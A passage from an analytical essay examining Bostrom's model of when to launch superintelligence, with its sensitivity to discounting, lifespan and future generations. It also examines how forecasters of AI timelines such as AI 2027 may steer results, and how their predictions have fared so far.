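| And diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting reduces the break-even risk from 97% to 44% because it removes most of the value of a much longer life. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33, while 40 expected years still count as 18. Here a person is discounting her own later years, so the arguments about fairness between generations don't apply directly.

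Discounting matters most when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 0.1% a year, discounting raises the best delay from zero to 142 years. Hardly anyone now alive would live to see that launch. In Bostrom's table for a 3% discount rate, which he calls medium, seven of the delays exceed 50 years, compared with one in the table without discounting, although he writes that discounting rarely causes very long delays unless the rate is quite high.

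Raising the discount rate can shorten the delay before launch if life afterwards is much better, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life stays equally good. If life becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

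The quality of life after launch has a limited effect on when to launch. Even if life became infinitely better, the best delay in that example would be 3.6 years at a 3% discount rate, because waiting would still improve the odds of surviving the launch.

For the third refinement, Bostrom uses the same kind of utility function as Jones, but applies it to years of life instead of consumption. He sets γ at 0.26, based on studies of how people value living longer. Someone with that γ would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, but would accept if winning multiplied their remaining life by at least 2.6. Across the studies' range for γ, from 0.15 to 0.35, the 8.4-year delay changes only to between 7.7 and 9 years. A γ of 1 or more, as Jones uses for consumption, would make immediate death infinitely bad in Bostrom's formula, so any risk would make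 an immediate launch unacceptable. The studies don't support a γ that high, but they covered only ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value more years after living for centuries.

### Priority to the worse off

The best delay varies widely between people, which an average hides. In the simple timing model, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. People whose lives are bad now also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

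Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off favours an earlier launch, though he doesn't calculate by how much. This holds if the worse off are people with few years left, since the old then get extra weight. If they are instead people who have lived few years so far, the young get extra weight and the launch moves later.

Bostrom also considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, superintelligence should be launched considerably later, since the old would gain little and the young could lose the years they expect to have. He rejects it, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of their last year in exchange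 for excellent health.

### A pause once the capability exists

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today. In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time until developers can build it from any pause before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system, then slow down as easy improvements run out. In his first scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. A 50% risk would fall to 35% after 0.3 years and 26% after 1.3 years.

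The best pause in this scenario is zero for an initial risk of 1%, 3.6 months for 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. The three non-zero pauses end exactly when the assumed phases end. Across the eight scenarios, 32 of the 44 non-zero pauses end at one of these points. When safety progress suddenly slows, the risk at which people should launch jumps, so a launch that was not yet worthwhile becomes worthwhile. The finding that a pause should last months or a few years therefore largely follows from the assumption that fast safety progress lasts for months or about a year.

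If people can speed up development, it is often best to do so. In a scenario where the capability is ten years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which launches it 8.7 years earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on safety research being several times more productive once the system exists, and on developers pausing then. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving development to less careful countries or becoming permanent, and says his analysis does not support any particular policy.

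Bostrom also models a developer who does not know the initial risk and learns about it from safety tests. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the results. Compared with the best fixed pause, this plan delays the average launch by more than a year in one scenario and brings it forward by two years in another. It raises expected utility by at most 3.6%, partly because the assumed tests are infrequent and not very informative.

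In the simple model, rerunning the calculation every year doesn't postpone the launch forever, as one reader worried it would. The risk falls in the meantime, so a rerun one year later gives a delay that is one year shorter. Bostrom describes a more realistic version of the problem, in which the people in charge are always too young and healthy to want an early launch, so each new group may put it off again.

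### Is the 1,400-year figure arbitrary?

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years seemed arbitrary, and that assuming a million or a billion years would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that his fuller models do not always favour immediate launch, even with billion-year lifespans.

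The simple timing model doesn't either. The table uses the original 2.5% death rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| Average life after the launch | Break-even risk, now or never | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
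| 1 billion years | almost 100% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

Raising the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to a billion changes the delays by only a few months. A longer life increases the value of a safer launch as much as that of an earlier one, so its length hardly matters beyond a few hundred years. It matters more whether superintelligence would extend life by decades or by centuries. The now-or-never result is more open to objections about lifespan, because in that model a long enough life can justify almost any risk.

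### Leaving out future people

Many readers objected more strongly to leaving out everyone not yet born. One argued that this choice determines the answer before any calculation, because if humanity should gamble to extend the present generation's lifespan, and only AI can extend it, then humanity should obviously gamble on AI. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, added that the model leaves out much of what living people want, such as good lives for their children and a world that doesn't end.

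Bostrom replied that this is not his overall view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He added that people also care about their parents, which favours an earlier launch, and that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

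If the goal is for humanity to survive, and superintelligence would remove nearly all later risk, then the danger of waiting is that humanity dies out in the meantime, rather than that individual people die. Replacing the 2.5% death rate with Stern's extinction hazard of 0.1% a year lowers the risk at which people should launch superintelligence from 19% to about 1%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 9 years to 38. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same kind of trade-off and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while people who care only about their own survival should accept more.

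Most people probably hold a view somewhere in between. The reader who found the misprint recoded the simple timing model and asked how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. The extra wait reduces the risk of extinction from 19% to 6%. If people gave up half their life expectancy, the delay would be at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. These runs use the 2.5% death rate, so they exaggerate the sacrifice. At a death rate of 1% or less, the 11-year wait would increase the life expectancy of people now alive.

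In his critical essay *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's formulas only partly support that reading, because they often favour waiting for years when the risk is high and safety research is making good progress.

### A chance of killing everyone, or the certainty of killing most people

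In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk in his models can also represent the expected share of people the launch kills. A reader pointed out that the first model therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. A 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

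Bostrom replied that the first model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He also argued that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technological progress, even if the numbers are the same. Some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, and if most people were certain to die, the survivors would be vastly better off than the dead.

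The reader answered that the problem remains in the later models, at lower levels of risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the simple timing model is when the risk is still 32%. He is right about the mathematics. Making extra years less valuable does not separate the two cases, because each person faces the same chance of death in both. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress may be sound, but his formulas don't include it.

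Other readers noted that a failed launch could be worse than death, such as if a few people used superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. The models count a failure only as the loss of all remaining years. If a failure were as bad as a success is good, the break-even risk in the first model would fall from 97% to 49%. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of losing control tolerable.

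### Living longer without superintelligence

All these delays depend on how fast people die while they wait, so better medicine would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the capability exists. In his first pause scenario, with a 50% initial risk, the best pause then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the discount rate is also 1.5% instead of 3%, it rises to 15 years. If the death rate instead doubles, perhaps because weaker AI has made the world more dangerous, the best pause stays at 1.3 years.

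A smaller gain in lifespan also lengthens the best delay. In the simple timing model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, doubling the remaining life without superintelligence from 40 years to 80 raises the best delay from 8 months to 6.6 years. Bostrom notes that if people became confident that a treatment for ageing was coming within five years, they might prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be much safer.

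A reader complained that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a treatment is. The main tables effectively set that probability to zero. Others asked why the paper ignores cryonics, which preserves people at death in the hope of reviving them later. If everyone were preserved and half of them could be revived, waiting would lead to roughly half as many permanent deaths.

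Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay for people now alive. He thinks cryonics has a decent chance of already working, but very few people sign up for it, and he considers progress in longevity medicine slow so far. He added that AI might speed up longevity medicine before it becomes superintelligent, which he counts as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

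## Can an analyst reach any conclusion, and what would expose it?

The coding-uplift example lets us test whether an analyst can get any answer she wants, because each of its three inputs has several defensible values. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 might double every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's surveys suggest, every 5 months, which is Kokotajlo's median, or every 7 months, which is well inside the range that Kwa's model implies for AI research as a whole. Current uplift might be 1.5, 2 or 3, and an Automated Coder might correspond to an uplift of 20 or 32. These values give 18 combinations, or 54 with three forms of growth. The table shows the wait for an Automated Coder in months from August 2026.

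| Form of growth | Shortest wait | Median wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 10 | 19 | 33 |
| Every doubling takes equally long | 11 | 22 | 42 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 13 | 26 | 53 |

The analyst can therefore get dates from June 2027 to January 2031 using only defensible inputs, but she can't get 2040. With Kokotajlo's inputs, a 2040 date would require each doubling to take two and a half times as long as the one before, or uplift to level off before it reaches the threshold. The charge that an analyst can reach any conclusion is false for this formula, but a range of three and a half years still gives her a lot of room to choose the result.

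The claim that an analyst can reach any conclusion is closer to the truth for models based on less data. In Bostrom's simple timing model, for example, changing the assumed rate of safety progress, which is unmeasured, can move the optimal delay by nearly ten years.

### How an honest analyst steers

A modeller can push a result towards what she expected without being dishonest. She must choose a range for each input, and the range that seems reasonable to her will probably be centred on what she already believes. She must also choose a curve, often from several that fit the data about equally well. If the result still looks wrong to her, she can adjust it by intuition.

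An analyst can also steer a result by choosing when to stop revising, which is harder to notice. Suppose a model's code has two bugs, one that makes the date two years too late and one that makes it a year too early. The first run comes out a year late. An analyst who expects an early date finds this odd, searches the code and fixes the first bug. The date is now a year too early, which is about what she expected, so she stops looking.

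An interpolation bug in the *AI 2027* forecast made Lifland's date nine months too early, and it went unnoticed until titotal ran the model backwards. Nobody has shown that the forecasters missed it because they liked the result, but it is the kind of bug people miss when they check a result less carefully because they like it.

The same evidence can also enter a model twice. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, in Kokotajlo's case from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of results from new AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for the horizon an Automated Coder needs, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both changes are defensible, since a model's score is evidence about the trend and its usefulness is evidence about the threshold. But both made the date earlier, and it is hard to rule out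 that the same good impression influenced both.

### Seventy-three teams with the same data

The best evidence on how much analysts' choices matter comes from other fields, where organisers have given many teams the same data. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams to use international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams submitted their plans before running their analyses, and the organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found.

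The teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect, 17% showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no clear effect. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

Breznau and colleagues catalogued 107 choices the teams had made, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. These choices, together with the researchers' expertise and beliefs, explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. The teams' attitudes to immigration were not significantly associated with their results.

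Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same estimates. They argue that ideology affects the estimates through the teams' modelling choices, so the earlier analysis hid its effect by holding those choices fixed. In their analysis, the typical estimate is at the 16th percentile for an anti-immigration team and the 63rd for a pro-immigration one, and five modelling choices account for about two thirds of the gap.

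Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) then reported in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that a coding error had excluded four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Correcting the error makes the effect statistically insignificant. The teams' results clearly varied widely, but the evidence that their beliefs influenced those results is weak. Analysts would still disagree even if none of them had a motive to favor a particular result.

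Part of the scatter in the teams' results came from ambiguity in the question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because they could combine two measures of immigration with six areas of policy. In an earlier study, 29 teams tested whether football referees were biased against darker-skinned players. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports that sociologists who reanalysed that study found four different interpretations of its research question.

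AI forecasters have had the same problem. Until August 2026, the members of the AI Futures Project had not settled whether their forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their documentation implied that the dates did, but Lifland and colleagues found that some members had been assuming they did not. All the members now forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible.

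Other results are less discouraging. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), one claim from each of 100 published studies was tested by at least five analysts, who reanalysed the original data independently. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same number as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% found the opposite effect. An AI model's conclusion may likewise be more reliable than its exact output. This comparison favours AI models, though, because the analysts all had data on what they were estimating, and nobody has data on an Automated Coder.

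### What the forecasters disclose

The AI Futures Project is unusually open about how it sets its inputs. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing parameters. They said they had done their best not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift inputs.

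Lifland describes a more careful attempt in episode 50 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast. For the original *AI 2027* forecast, he had assumed each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before, because that seemed roughly reasonable. For the newer model, he first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, without working out what his answers implied for the growth factor, and then chose the factor that best matched them. He also gave some weight to fitting past data, but felt conflicted about this because his reasons for expecting superexponential growth hardly depend on that data.

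Setting inputs without seeing the resulting date stops an analyst from tuning them until the date looks right. It doesn't remove the beliefs that led her to expect that date, and it works poorly for simple formulas because she can work out the result in her head. For example, if uplift has about four doublings to go, a doubling time of 5 months means a wait of about 20 months.

Lifland also told AXRP that the dates in the *AI 2027* story did not come from the published forecasts. The story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. His median had moved later by publication, but shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The timeline and takeoff forecasts came later in the project and mainly explained the group's reasoning. The whole team still considered 2027 among the most likely years, but a reader could easily assume that the model had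 produced that date.

The forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand. In August, Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier and narrowed his distribution slightly. Lifland moved his date later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead limited the time from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips. For each simulation, he drew the limit at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit.

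Readers can see these adjustments because the group publishes the model's output alongside its own forecasts. It is hard to tell whether the adjustments help. The model behind *AI 2027* gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. He moved it to 2030, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected AI to automate all AI research in 2027. If he is right, the adjustment made his forecast less accurate.

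### Do three methods that agree count as three?

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He says he guessed the inputs before calculating the results. The agreement should add less confidence if the three methods could be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of 12 months, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two methods. The average of three methods then has an error with a standard deviation of

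12 × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ 3)

If the errors are independent, r is zero and this comes to about 7 months, so three methods are much better than one. If r is 0.8, it comes to 11 months, and the second and third methods add almost nothing.

The three methods are more likely to agree closely if they share errors, so close agreement doesn't show whether their errors are independent. If the errors were independent, the difference between two methods' dates would have a standard deviation of 17 months, and close agreement among all three would be unlikely. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation would be less than 8 months.

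Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three of his methods, and all three feed into the same projections of compute and research staff. Changing the method hardly moved his date, but the August medians of the three forecasters, who used the same equations, were 26 months apart. This suggests that the date depends more on who sets the inputs than on which trend they extend. A stronger test would give each method to a different person and keep them from comparing dates until everyone had finished.

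### Practices that expose steering

| Practice | What it can catch | Use in AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Setting inputs before seeing outputs | Tuning the inputs until the answer looks right | The AI Futures Project tries to, with one declared exception |
| Publishing the code | Bugs, and differences between the model and its description | The AI Futures Project does |
| Publishing break-even values | A verdict that depends on one doubtful input | Jones and Bostrom do for acceptable risk, but timeline forecasters rarely do |
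| Showing many specifications | A curve or method chosen for its result | METR did for its estimate of acceleration at Anthropic |
| Rebuilding by outsiders | Hidden assumptions, misprints and mistakes in units | titotal did for *AI 2027*, and a reader did for Bostrom's timing model |
| Testing on past data | Errors that imply an impossible past | titotal did for *AI 2027*, and the newer model simulates past years |
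| Sensitivity auditing | Misleading framing, or the wrong question | Apparently nobody has done a full audit |

Showing many specifications is called multiverse analysis. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* presents it as a response to the freedom analysts have, and cites a study in which 70 teams analysed one set of brain scans and no two prepared the data the same way. The 54 versions of the coding example are a small multiverse. Their weakness is that one person listed the options, and real analysts differ in ways that nobody thinks to list. When Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 versions of their analysis, 23 listed choices explained 16% of the variation, over three times the share they could explain among the real teams.

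Outsiders who rebuild a model can find what its makers overlooked. Jones ran his spending model 10 million times, but this could not reveal an apparent mismatch of units because every run contained it.

Past data are useful for exposing bugs, such as the one that made a model show AI tools slowing researchers down in 2022. They are much less useful for choosing between curves that give similar values for the past, and they can't test a parameter that the modeller has already fitted to them. The AI Futures Project's newer model starts its simulation in the 2010s but uses data from those years to set how quickly research gets harder, so a good match with that period would partly result from the fitting.

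In 2013, Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, which checks how people use a model as well as its numbers. Under its seven rules, an auditor looks for mathematics that serves mainly to impress, unstated assumptions, and input ranges kept too narrow because honest ones would leave no clear answer. The rules also require modellers to find the sensitive assumptions before critics do, publish enough for others to check, answer the question that matters to those affected, and test the uncertainties thoroughly.

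An auditor of *AI 2027* would have asked why the forecast fixed the rate at which successive doublings get shorter, since changing that rate could move the predicted date by years. titotal's essay did much of this auditing after publication. An auditor might also have asked why the scenario kept a year that its lead author no longer considered his median estimate.

### The record so far

Forecasters can't control what happens, but whoever grades their forecasts still has choices to make. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) converted their scenario's numerical predictions into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were far behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by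 mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

In February 2026 their overall figure was 65%, based on averaging over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, but they considered that a worse indicator. The grade for time horizons depended on the baseline. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken line in the group's widely shared graph.

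In August, Lifland and colleagues used newer data, removed some of the older predictions, and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Their largest miss was on a survey measure of public attention to AI. Public attention is a weak indicator of how fast AI is improving, so leaving it out would have raised the grade.

AI's contribution to research speed was also well behind the scenario in August, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the scenario's start. In November, METR's estimates put that contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Grades can change this quickly when nobody measures the underlying quantity well. The people who wrote the scenario assigned all these grades, though they publish their individual gradings.

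Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's score for AI on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
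| 80% time horizon, as most forecasters saw it | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Superforecasters' figure for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s figure for the largest AI company's annualised revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous one by the end of 2027.

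Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. He thinks he may have been too optimistic only about revenue, where his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but notes that it described its writers' most likely year, which was earlier than their median.

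Modellers can steer towards a moderate-sounding answer as easily as an alarming one, and this record counts against the suspicion that forecasters mostly favour dramatic answers. Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster trend continued. Cotra made a similar choice when she assumed slower algorithmic progress than her main source had measured.

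However, the misses are not independent, because the continuation of the faster trend explains many of them. The exponential and superexponential curves in the *AI 2027* forecast also stay within a factor of two of each other for about eighteen months, so a good score over that period is only weak evidence of which curve is right. Probabilities of catastrophe have no comparable track record.

### Are flawed models worth publishing?

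titotal concluded that people should not popularise forecasts like *AI 2027*, because readers make serious life decisions based on what he considers a shoddy toy model. In physics, he wrote, people take a model seriously when it has a strong conceptual justification or has been checked against data. He recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

Another critic, who had reworked the forecast's code, thought publishing such models was fine but objected to the presentation. In his view, the assumption of superexponential growth largely determined the result, so the forecasters should have stated it at the start and tested what happens without it. Lifland replied that a more rigorous version would have taken much longer and would probably have reached similar conclusions about whether advanced AI by 2027 was plausible. The critic doubted that. Others worry that pages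 of numbers will persuade readers who feel unable to dispute them.

Defenders of the forecast answer that people who ignore a flawed model still act on some model, usually an unstated one in which little changes. They think the decisions they have seen people make because of short timelines, such as saving less or changing careers, are reasonable hedges. They also doubt that there is always a plan that holds up across different timelines. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years might join a government now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade gaining expertise, and a compromise could work poorly in either case. Lifland told AXRP that forecasters can't avoid relying on intuition until they agree on a trend to extend and on what its levels mean.

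Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the decision. In the August forecasts, Kokotajlo put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2029 above 50%, Halstead put it at 50%, and Lifland put it somewhere between 10% and 50%. A precaution that costs €1 million and would save €10 million if the AI arrived by then is worth taking at any probability above 10%, so all three forecasts support it, and more precise ones wouldn't change the decision. But a career change that makes sense only above 50% is worth making on Kokotajlo's forecast and not on Lifland's, so quoting only one of the two would give false precision.
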